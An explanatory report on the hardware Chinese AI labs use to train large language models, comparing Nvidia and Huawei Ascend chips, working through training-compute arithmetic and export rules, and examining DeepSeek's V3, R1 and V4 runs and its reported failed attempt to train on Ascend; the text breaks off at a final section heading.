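# Which chips Chinese AI labs train their largest models on

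## How large models are trained, and on which chips

Companies train large language models on thousands of accelerators, which are processors designed for AI arithmetic. Chinese AI labs have trained most of their leading models on accelerators from the American company Nvidia. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei sells the main domestic alternative, called Ascend, and Baidu and Alibaba design their own chips. Buyers in China took about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in a Chinese financial news report, 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million of them, Huawei 812,000, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head 265,000 and Baidu's chip affiliate Kunlunxin about 116,000.

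Sales figures do not show how buyers use the chips. Chinese labs now run many finished models on domestic chips, but they have been slower to train models on them. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, a South China Morning Post article of 17 June, Shen (2026) knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, has since reported training LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on domestic chips. Judging such a report requires knowing which stage of the model's development it covers and how the lab counts its chips.

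### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A model consists of parameters, the numbers it learns, and reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of training. The parameters start out random, and the lab adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) treats pre-training as the stage with the most computing and the most communication between chips, and so the hardest to carry out on unsuitable hardware.

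Arithmetic speed usually limits pre-training, because the chips process many tokens together and use each parameter they fetch from memory in many calculations. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that large matrix multiplications, which are this kind of work, kept the arithmetic units on half of an Ascend chip about 80% busy while using no more than about a fifth of the memory bandwidth. Pre-training also needs a lot of memory capacity and fast links between chips, because no single chip can hold a large model.

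Post-training is a smaller amount of training that teaches the pre-trained model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Part of it repeats the pre-training procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Another part, reinforcement learning, has the model generate answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, so it resembles inference as much as it resembles pre-training.

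Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it has two phases. During prefill the model processes the whole prompt at once, which again takes mostly arithmetic. During decode it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every token. If a model uses 20 billion parameters per token, at one byte each, a chip that reads 3.2 terabytes per second can generate at most 160 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that one fetch serves all of them, but the stored context of every conversation also takes up memory. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can therefore be quite good for decode even if it is poor for pre-training. Inference also splits easily into separate jobs, so a fault in one group of chips does not stop the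 others.

### One step of training

A training run repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The cluster takes a batch of text, typically millions of tokens, and splits it among the chips. In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the model's layers, which are mostly large matrix multiplications, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training error, called the loss, is high when the model assigned low probability to the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much a slight change in that parameter would change the loss. This requires the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the chips must either keep them in memory or recompute them.

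Different chips process different text and get different gradients, so they have to exchange the gradients over the network and average them. A rule called the optimizer then uses the result to update the parameters. The most common type of optimizer keeps two running averages for every parameter, along with a high-precision copy of the parameter itself. This usually comes to 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters therefore needs 3.2 terabytes, the entire memory of forty 80-gigabyte chips, not counting intermediate results.

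All the chips wait for the averaged gradients, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands. The software therefore saves the state of the run at intervals, in a file called a checkpoint. Failures are routine even on mature hardware. According to Rahman, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about one every three hours. After a failure, the engineers replace the faulty part and restart from the last checkpoint, losing the work done since. They may also go back to a checkpoint after a loss spike, which is a sudden rise in the training error. Loss spikes can come from bad data, an unstable training recipe or a chip that computes wrongly without reporting a fault.

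Software matters as much as the chips. Engineers write the model in a framework such as PyTorch or Huawei's MindSpore. The framework calls operators (also called kernels), which are low-level programs that each carry out one calculation on one kind of chip. Nvidia's operator library is part of its CUDA software, and Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN. If a model uses an unusual form of attention (the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones), someone has to write a fast operator for it. Training also requires a fast operator for the backward pass, which inference doesn't use.

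### Dividing the work among chips

Labs combine several ways of splitting a model and its data:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. The groups exchange gradients once per step.
- **Tensor parallelism** cuts the matrices inside each layer into pieces, one per chip. The chips must combine their partial results within every layer.
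- **Pipeline parallelism** gives successive blocks of layers to successive chips, which pass their results along. Some chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and empties.
- **Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It places the experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

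Zuo and colleagues explain that data and pipeline parallelism put modest traffic on the network between servers, whereas tensor and expert parallelism require chips to exchange data often and with little delay. Many operators therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism inside one server, where the links are fastest, and this limits how they can divide a very large model.

Huawei groups its accelerators into supernodes, with links fast enough that they work almost as one machine. Its CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend chips in 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Bandwidth between its servers is less than 3% below the bandwidth within a server. Zuo and colleagues spread experts over 256 processors and timed how long it took to collect their results. The supernode took 149 microseconds, against 360 for Nvidia H800s on a conventional network between servers. Most of the paper's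 authors work for Huawei and the test concerned inference, but expert parallelism sends the same kind of traffic in training. Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 such supernodes were in place, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

### How much arithmetic, and how well the chips do it

A simple rule gives the size of a training run:

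operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it computes gradients both for the parameters and for the data flowing between layers. Training therefore takes about six operations per active parameter per token. In an MoE model, each token passes through only a few experts, so the inactive parameters add almost nothing to the arithmetic, though they still fill memory. Llama 3.1-405B has no experts and uses all its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Meta reported. The rule leaves out part of the attention calculation, which grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the operations needed to train on very long documents.

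Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) compares this necessary work with what the chips could do at full speed:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, needs 120 billion operations per training token. A cluster of 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 500 trillion operations per second, has a total peak of 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the cluster processes 5 million tokens per second, it does 6 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, an MFU of 30%. Training on 10 trillion tokens would then take about 23 days, or about 17 at an MFU of 40%.

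MFU counts only operations that the model needs, so recalculating intermediate results lowers it even though the chips are busy. It also depends on the peak speed used as the denominator, and sources disagree about that figure for several Chinese chips.

### The chips

Peak speeds here are in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Many newer chips can also compute in FP8, an 8-bit format, at about double the speed, and some labs train partly in it.

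Nvidia publishes specifications for its chips, so the figures are fairly reliable. The H800 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has slower links between chips. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI chips, puts their speed at 400 gigabytes per second. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, 141 gigabytes according to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct*. The H20 has slower arithmetic than the H100, but its memory is larger and faster than the H800's. It appears to have 96 gigabytes, based on a comparison from the market researcher TrendForce.

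Figures for the Ascend 910B are less certain. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an unofficial specification page, gives 320 TFLOPS and 64 gigabytes and labels both as the maker's claims. Rahman uses the same numbers. The link speed in the table comes from the same page but has no such label, so it deserves less trust. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates chips with a composite score, and its datasheet-based and empirically calibrated results for the 910B differ by about 31%. Sources disagree about the peak speed of the 910B's successor, the 910C. Rahman uses 600 TFLOPS, while the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis credits a 384-chip system with 300,000, or about 780 per chip. The 8-bit efficiency figures of Zuo and colleagues imply about 750 at 16 bits. Because the last two figures are close, 750 to 780 is the better estimate.

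The current Ascend 950 comes in two versions built on the same compute die, according to the research group Epoch AI. The 950PR suits prefill, while the 950DT has much faster memory for decode and training. Huawei announced 144 gigabytes of memory for the 950DT, but its page for the Atlas 950 supernode lists 96. Dividing the totals on that page by the system's 64 chips gives about 490 TFLOPS per chip at 16 bits and 920 in FP8. The per-chip figures for an air-cooled Huawei server are about 13% lower. At 16 bits, a 950DT is therefore slower than a 910C. Its advantages for training are FP8 support, which the 910C lacks, and links with roughly twice the bandwidth, so a lab that trains only in 16 bits would benefit less.

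TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) puts Baidu's Kunlun P800 at 345 TFLOPS, close to the A100 and the 910B. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* gives the memory and link speed of Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, launched in May 2026. The hardware site Wccftech gives the M890's peak as 600 TFLOPS and calls it comparable to the A100's. The A100 comes near 600 only when counted on the assumption that half the entries in a matrix are zero, and the M890 figure may rest on the same assumption.

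| Chip | Peak at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | Memory and its speed | Links to other chips | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 GB, 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Rahman; Nvidia |
| Nvidia H800 | about 990 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Zuo and colleagues; *SMC-AI* |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB, 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Nvidia; TrendForce |
| Nvidia H200 | about 990 | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Nvidia; TechRadar |
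| Ascend 910B | 320 | 64 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 392 GB/s | Rahman; EvoKernel |
| Ascend 910C, two dies | 600 to 780 | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s | Rahman; SemiAnalysis; Tom's Hardware |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 in FP8 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Tom's Hardware |
| Ascend 950DT | 425 to 490; 800 to 920 in FP8 | 96 GB, 4.0 TB/s | 1,680 GB/s | Huawei |
| Kunlun P800 | 345 | no confirmed figure | no confirmed figure | TechInsights |
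| Zhenwu M890 | 600 (basis unclear) | 144 GB | 800 GB/s | Yicai Global; Wccftech |

On these figures, a 910C has about three quarters of the peak speed of an H800 and about five times that of an H20. The gap between makers can be wider in how much of that peak their chips reach in real training.

The 910C is also hard to count because it is a package of two identical dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. Zuo and colleagues count packages, so their supernode has 384 processors, but Huawei's cluster software counts dies. The company's manual page *A200T A3 Box8 SuperPoD/Atlas 800I A3 SuperPoD/Atlas 800T A3 SuperPoD* describes a server with eight modules of two "processors" each, and a job on that server can request up to 16. A lab that reports 10,000 Ascend processors may therefore have 10,000 packages or 5,000. Multiplying a count of dies by the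 peak performance of a whole package halves the calculated MFU, and multiplying a count of packages by the peak of one die doubles it. Huawei's researchers also often write just "Ascend 910", which could mean the 910C or an older chip with a single die.

### What Nvidia could sell to China, and when

American export rules determine which Nvidia chips a Chinese lab could buy legally at a given time. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the A100 and H100, using a test that combined arithmetic speed with the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which passed because their links were slower. In October 2023 the department dropped the link test, which brought both chips under the restrictions, and Nvidia designed the H20. The US government halted H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then agreed in July to grant licences and in August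 made them conditional on receiving 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government, and a Commerce Department rule of January 2026 set up case-by-case review. China has also told state-funded data centres not to use foreign chips. The US chip restrictions apply to sales, so a lab that bought H800s in early 2023 could lawfully go on training with them for years. Labs could also rent computing abroad for a long time, until a US rule on remote access in November 2026.

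### Evidence about training hardware

The evidence is uneven because the rules give labs a reason to say little about their Nvidia chips, while Chinese chip makers benefit when customers praise their chips in public.

The strongest evidence of which chips trained a model is a technical report that names the chip and the configuration. If the report also gives the number of chips, the active parameters, the tokens and the duration, a reader can use the rule above to check whether the run was possible at a believable MFU. The report can still leave out failed attempts or earlier experiments on other hardware, and its authors may work for the company that sells the chips.

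Companies more often say only that they trained a model on "domestic computing power". They put their reputations behind the claim, which gives it some weight, but they don't disclose who made the chips or how many they used, so nobody can check the arithmetic. "Trained" may also mean either pre-training from random parameters or only post-training a model that was pre-trained on Nvidia chips.

Failures often become public only through anonymous sources in the press, because labs and chip makers have little reason to announce them. However, readers cannot tell what a source saw, or whether three outlets spoke to three people or to one. Most allegations by officials come from Americans who accuse a lab of using restricted chips. These allegations may rest on intelligence that no journalist has, but officials seldom publish it. Their government is also a party to the dispute, so an allegation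 without documents ranks below press reports that agree in detail.

Released code is the weakest evidence of which chips a model was trained on. Code for Ascend chips shows that somebody prepared the model to run on them, usually for inference. Huawei supplies an adapter that lets developers move PyTorch programs to Ascend with few changes, as Zuo and colleagues describe, so a model with Ascend code could have been trained on other chips. Number formats are slightly better evidence. A lab that describes training in FP8 is unlikely to have used 910Cs, which have no FP8 arithmetic. Finished weights in FP8 are much weaker evidence, since a lab can convert them after training in 16 bits.

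## DeepSeek V3 and R1, trained on Nvidia H800s

The Hangzhou lab DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained both on Nvidia's H800 and published the number of chips, the training hours and the methods, which makes these the best-documented large training runs by a Chinese lab on Nvidia hardware. The publications cover only particular runs, and outside estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had in total vary widely.

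### High-Flyer's A100 cluster

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any US restrictions, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. In early 2025 the two companies still often shared staff and computers.

DeepSeek's paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, which has about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each. To save money, the engineers chose A100s that plug into ordinary PCIe slots and gave each server one network card instead of the nine in Nvidia's DGX-A100 server. Each chip multiplied matrices at about 83% of the speed of a chip in a DGX-A100, and the cluster cost about half as much as a DGX cluster.

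This design suited the models of 2021, many of which had fewer than a billion parameters. Large language models need faster links, so the engineers later joined the cards in pairs with NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips. They also wrote their own communication software to make up for the cheaper hardware. They had therefore worked with slow links for years before they trained V3 on the H800.

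### What V3's training took

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek then extended the length of text it could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, and finished with post-training.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
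|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training took less than two months. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks and no loss spikes that it could not recover from.

The $5.576 million is the GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so it does not show what DeepSeek spent on chips or staff. DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Some of that omitted work was large. To test 8-bit training, the team trained a model about the size of V2, V3's predecessor, on roughly a trillion tokens, and did a 16-bit run for comparison. V2 has 21 billion active parameters, so one such run takes about 4% of the computation of V3's pre-training. V3's post-training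 also used reasoning examples from an R1-series model, and the table does not include the training of that model.

Many people nevertheless thought the figure of about $6 million was the full cost of developing V3. Patel and colleagues objected that developing V3's memory-saving form of attention alone had taken a team several months.

The published numbers for V3 are consistent, although others doubted that so few GPU-hours could be enough. The rule for the size of a training run gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's pre-training, and Llama 3.1-405B took about 11.5 times as many. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta spent 30.84 million GPU-hours on Llama 3.1-405B, which is about 11 times V3's total. The two companies therefore got similar amounts of computation from each GPU-hour, and V3 needed fewer GPU-hours mainly because so few of its parameters are active.

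*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a measured training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on the 2,048 chips. The MFU was a believable 39% to 44%, depending on how attention is counted. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, which matches the time implied by the GPU-hours. Both figures come from DeepSeek, so the match shows that they are consistent but doesn't independently verify them.

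### Working around slow links

NVLink connects the eight H800s inside a server. It gives each chip 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, down from 900 on the H100. That figure counts both directions, so a chip can send at most 200 gigabytes per second, and about 160 in practice. The links between servers are slower, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. V3 uses these links heavily because 58 of its 61 layers contain experts.

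The engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. They divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Without tensor parallelism, each chip had to hold more data, so they saved memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results and storing the optimizer's running averages in 16 bits.

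They also changed the model to reduce traffic between servers. Each expert layer has 256 experts to choose from, 32 per server, and each token goes to eight of them. If those eight were on eight different servers, a chip would have to send the token over the slow network eight times. V3 limits each token to four servers:

1. The model scores all 256 experts for the token.
2. For each server, it adds up the two highest scores among the experts there, and it keeps the four servers with the highest sums.
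3. It selects the eight highest-scoring experts on those four servers.
4. The sending chip transmits the token once to each server. The receiving chip forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold the chosen experts.

V3 sends each token to at most four servers, so the token crosses the slow network at most four times, though it may miss a high-scoring expert on a fifth server. NVLink is about 3.2 times as fast as the network, so a token can reach an average of 3.2 experts per server without extra delay. V3 needs an average of only two per server when a token uses all four servers, so even the H800's reduced NVLink was fast enough for this traffic. The network between servers was the tighter limit, and it would also have constrained H100s with the same network cards. The export rules played a larger part in ruling out tensor parallelism than in the four-server limit.

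Communication would still have taken about as long as calculation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Chips that waited for each transfer to finish would have been idle about half the time. The team wrote a schedule called DualPipe so that chips could calculate and communicate at once. It splits the work in a layer into computing attention, sending tokens to experts, running the experts, and collecting the results. It then pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so that a chip calculates for one batch while the other batch's data is in transit. Batches enter the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the idle time as it fills and empties. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, including about 2.1 seconds of idle time in the pipeline.

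DualPipe's drawbacks are that it requires two copies of the model's parameters and uses 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication instead of calculation. The engineers also wrote some of the communication code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, so another lab would have to rewrite that code to run it on an Ascend chip.

### Training in 8 bits

DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format, for speed. The format also reduces the data sent between chips. Tokens are sent to their experts in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves that part of the traffic. The results come back in 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so total traffic to and from the experts falls by about a quarter.

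Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so the software has to scale each group of numbers to fit. If a group contains one unusually large number, the scaling pushes the others towards zero and they lose precision. The engineers limited this loss by scaling numbers in small groups of 128 for the data passing through the model, and in blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters.

The H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits of the running sum when they add up FP8 products. In a preliminary test with random matrices, this produced errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 multiplications and continued adding there in 32 bits. DeepSeek kept attention and several other sensitive calculations in higher precision throughout.

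In trials on two smaller models, the loss from FP8 training stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek described V3 as the first demonstration of FP8 training on an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues wrote that leading US labs had trained in FP8 for some time. Labs with unrestricted chips have the same reason to use FP8, so it was only partly a response to the export rules.

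### R1's reinforcement learning

DeepSeek built R1 by post-training V3's base model. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning. For each question, the model generated 16 answers, and a program scored them by checking the final result or running the code. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek then trained R1 from the same base in several stages, combining reinforcement learning with written examples.

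The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first appeared in January without the training cost. DeepSeek disclosed the cost in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, as CTV News reported. The team used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the written examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

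News reports put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. About two thirds of that went to R1-Zero and $82,000 to R1's own run. The total excludes the base model, which cost roughly another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, because those ran on A100s and the total includes only H800 hours.

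The supplement to the Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how the software fitted R1's reinforcement learning into the chips' memory. The software loaded the model to generate answers, then other models to help evaluate them, then the model again to update its parameters. After each phase, it moved the models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next. The updates used DualPipe, as V3's pre-training had.

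### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek has documented the 10,000 A100s and a training cluster of just over 2,000 H800s. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the cluster's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number down. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had also said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Neither statement includes the company's total number of chips, and it could have had H800s outside this cluster.

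Outside estimates are much higher. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The German technology site heise suggested in *DeepSeek* that Wang may have confused the H100 with Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which also includes the H800 and H20.

Patel and colleagues also estimated around 50,000 chips, but their figure covered all Hopper models. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. If the other 30,000 are H20s, those chips have the combined peak speed of only about 4,500 H800s, and the whole stock would have about half the computing power that Wang's figure implies. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips across several locations and used them for trading, research and inference as well as training. The article estimates spending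 on servers at about $1.6 billion. It presents the chip counts as beliefs and refers readers to SemiAnalysis's own accelerator model for the details, so the counts are much weaker evidence than DeepSeek's figures for V3.

The 10,000 H100s are contentious because the US had restricted that chip since October 2022. "Access" could also mean chips outside China, which a company could lawfully rent at the time. US officials suspected DeepSeek of holding unauthorized H100s, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Nvidia replied that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions on them took effect. DeepSeek names only H800s and A100s in its accounts of V3 and R1. It could therefore have trained both models on lawfully bought chips, but it remains unclear whether it also had H100s.

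Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 used in January because the figure would reveal a larger stock of chips. The figures DeepSeek later published do not support this, since they show that R1 was trained on 512 chips, a quarter of the 2,048 used for V3. But these figures cover only the final runs, and DeepSeek may have used many more chips for experiments. A larger stock would also be consistent with the published hours for V3, because a lab can own 20,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them.

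DeepSeek did almost none of this computing on Chinese chips. It had announced partnerships with Huawei by January 2025, but according to Patel and colleagues, it had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips.

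## DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips, and what followed

DeepSeek's work with Huawei began with inference, which went much better than its later attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 28 January 2025, shortly after R1's release, Huawei's leaders ordered its cloud business to support DeepSeek's models. Over the Lunar New Year holiday the two companies got V3 and R1 running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips, according to a book by the Zhejiang University academic Fang Xingdong, cited in 财联社's *国芯训练国模* (2026).

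### The failed training of R2

On 14 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Three people told the newspaper that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia after R1 came out, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*. The same people said persistent technical problems had led DeepSeek to go back to Nvidia for training and use Ascend for inference.

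Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. insideHPC attributes this to "sources" without saying how many. DeepSeek was also still trying to make R2 compatible with Ascend for inference, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles*.

DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May. The Financial Times gave the chip problems as the main reason for the delay, according to Investing.com's *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). Data labelling also took longer than expected, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek delays next AI model amid Huawei chip challenges*. TrendForce also cites a June Reuters report that chief executive Liang Wenfeng was dissatisfied with R2's performance, and the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, which blamed poor training data and a severe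 shortage of high-end GPUs. DeepSeek might therefore have missed May even if the Ascend run had worked. A shortage of Nvidia chips would also have given it a reason to try Ascend regardless of what officials wanted.

None of these accounts includes a reply from DeepSeek or Huawei, so the story relies on one newspaper's anonymous sources. The story is believable because three people agreed on the main points and later events fit it. In November 2026, Cailian Press (财联社) still described Ascend's role at DeepSeek as mainly inference.

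It is unclear how large the failed run was or which stage of training it covered. DeepSeek had made R1 by post-training V3's base model on 512 H800s. If it planned to make R2 the same way, the failure may have been in reinforcement learning, and would be weak evidence about pre-training on Ascend chips.

### What later accounts added

The Financial Times's sources also described Chinese chips as less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links and weaker software. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* presents this as a general comparison by industry sources, but Digital Watch presented the same weaknesses as the reasons DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. TBPN Digest (2025) went further, citing "interconnect failures and memory problems at scale". DeepSeek may well have had such problems, but nobody with direct knowledge has described them publicly.

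Other details also changed. TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay* names the Ascend 910C as the faulty chip and the H20 as its replacement. The 910C is a reasonable guess because it was Huawei's best chip at the time. The H20 is less convincing for training, since it has only about a fifth of the 910C's peak speed and DeepSeek already had H800s. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) credits the story to Reuters and links the official pressure to the American halt on H20 sales in April. The other accounts say only that the pressure came after R1's release. Investing.com also says DeepSeek developed R1 largely on H20s, which contradicts DeepSeek's own figures.

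DeepSeek's published methods suggest a more ordinary explanation, though this is an inference. The company had closely tailored its training software to the H800, so engineers would have had to rewrite parts of it for Ascend and then work out whether any fault came from the new code, the chips or the model. The 910C has no FP8 arithmetic, so they would also have had to give up 8-bit training, and the chip's peak 16-bit speed is about 60% below the H800's peak FP8 speed. They would have had only four months to do this, between R1's release and the planned launch in May.

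DeepSeek appears never to have released a model called R2. In August 2025 it released V3.1, an update of V3 that could answer either directly or after reasoning at length. Once the main model could reason, DeepSeek had less need for a separate R series. It released V4 in April 2026, and *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) described it as the successor to both V3 and R1.

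According to The Decoder, DeepSeek trained V3.1 with a number format called UE8M0, which the company said suited a coming generation of Chinese chips. The format can represent only powers of two, so it is useful for the factors that scale each group of FP8 numbers. This suggests that DeepSeek was preparing its models for Chinese chips with FP8 support, but it did not say that it had trained V3.1 on any.

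### What DeepSeek published about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes on 24 April 2026. According to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion. The rule for the size of a training run gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Pro, three times as many as for V3, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash.

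Unlike the V3 report, the V4 report does not give the type or number of chips, the GPU-hours or the cost. The amount of computation is not enough to identify the hardware either. At the speed DeepSeek measured for V3, its cluster of 2,048 H800s could have pre-trained both V4 models in about 200 days. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V4 without newer chips, although experiments and post-training would have required more computing.

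Huawei's chips do appear in the report's account of expert parallelism. DeepSeek wrote a program that divides the experts into small groups called waves. While the chips calculate for one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and send back the results of the one before. DeepSeek validated the scheme on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference and up to 1.96 times for work such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. At the time, it published only the CUDA version.

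This test shows that DeepSeek had one important component working on Ascend chips. It does not show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on those chips, because the measurements are of text generation. However, DeepSeek could have used Ascend chips to generate answers during reinforcement learning while Nvidia chips updated the parameters.

DeepSeek also calculated how fast the links between chips must be to hide communication completely behind computation. For each token an expert processes, V4-Pro performs 6 × 7,168 × 3,072 operations and moves 3 × 7,168 bytes, so each GB/s of bandwidth can support about 6.1 TFLOPS. A 910C with a peak of about 750 TFLOPS would need roughly 120 GB/s, and its links carry about 390 GB/s in each direction. An H800 working in FP8 would need about 320 GB/s, but its network between servers provides 50 GB/s.

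V4 also drops V3's rule that each token could be sent to at most four servers. The change would suit a Huawei supernode and one of Nvidia's newer systems with fast links across a whole rack equally well. DeepSeek's only explanation is that it redesigned how it divides the work to keep training efficient.

Other parts of the report point more clearly to Nvidia:

- DeepSeek built V4's training software on V3's and kept DualPipe in modified form.
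- Its description of the backward pass refers to "SMs", the processing units of an Nvidia chip, and its engineers checked new operators bit for bit against hand-written CUDA versions.
- Late in training, the team prepared the model for 4-bit weights by converting them back to 8 bits for the calculations, so that it could reuse its "existing FP8 training framework".

DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips. The best clue is the FP8 framework, because it would not suit the 910C, and the Ascend 950 was still scarce. 财联社 quotes a notice on DeepSeek's website at V4's release, in which the company expected supernodes with the 950 to become available in volume only in the second half of 2026.

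DeepSeek had trained V3 without rollbacks, but it reported that the loss spiked repeatedly during V4's training and that returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The engineers traced the spikes to unusually large values in the expert layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. To fix this, they had the software go back a short way whenever a spike occurred and temporarily choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which added about 20% to the training time while it was active. They also capped some of the values inside the experts. *DeepSeek-V4* treats the spikes as a problem with the model and does not mention faulty chips. DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why the two fixes work.

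### Claims about V4's training chips
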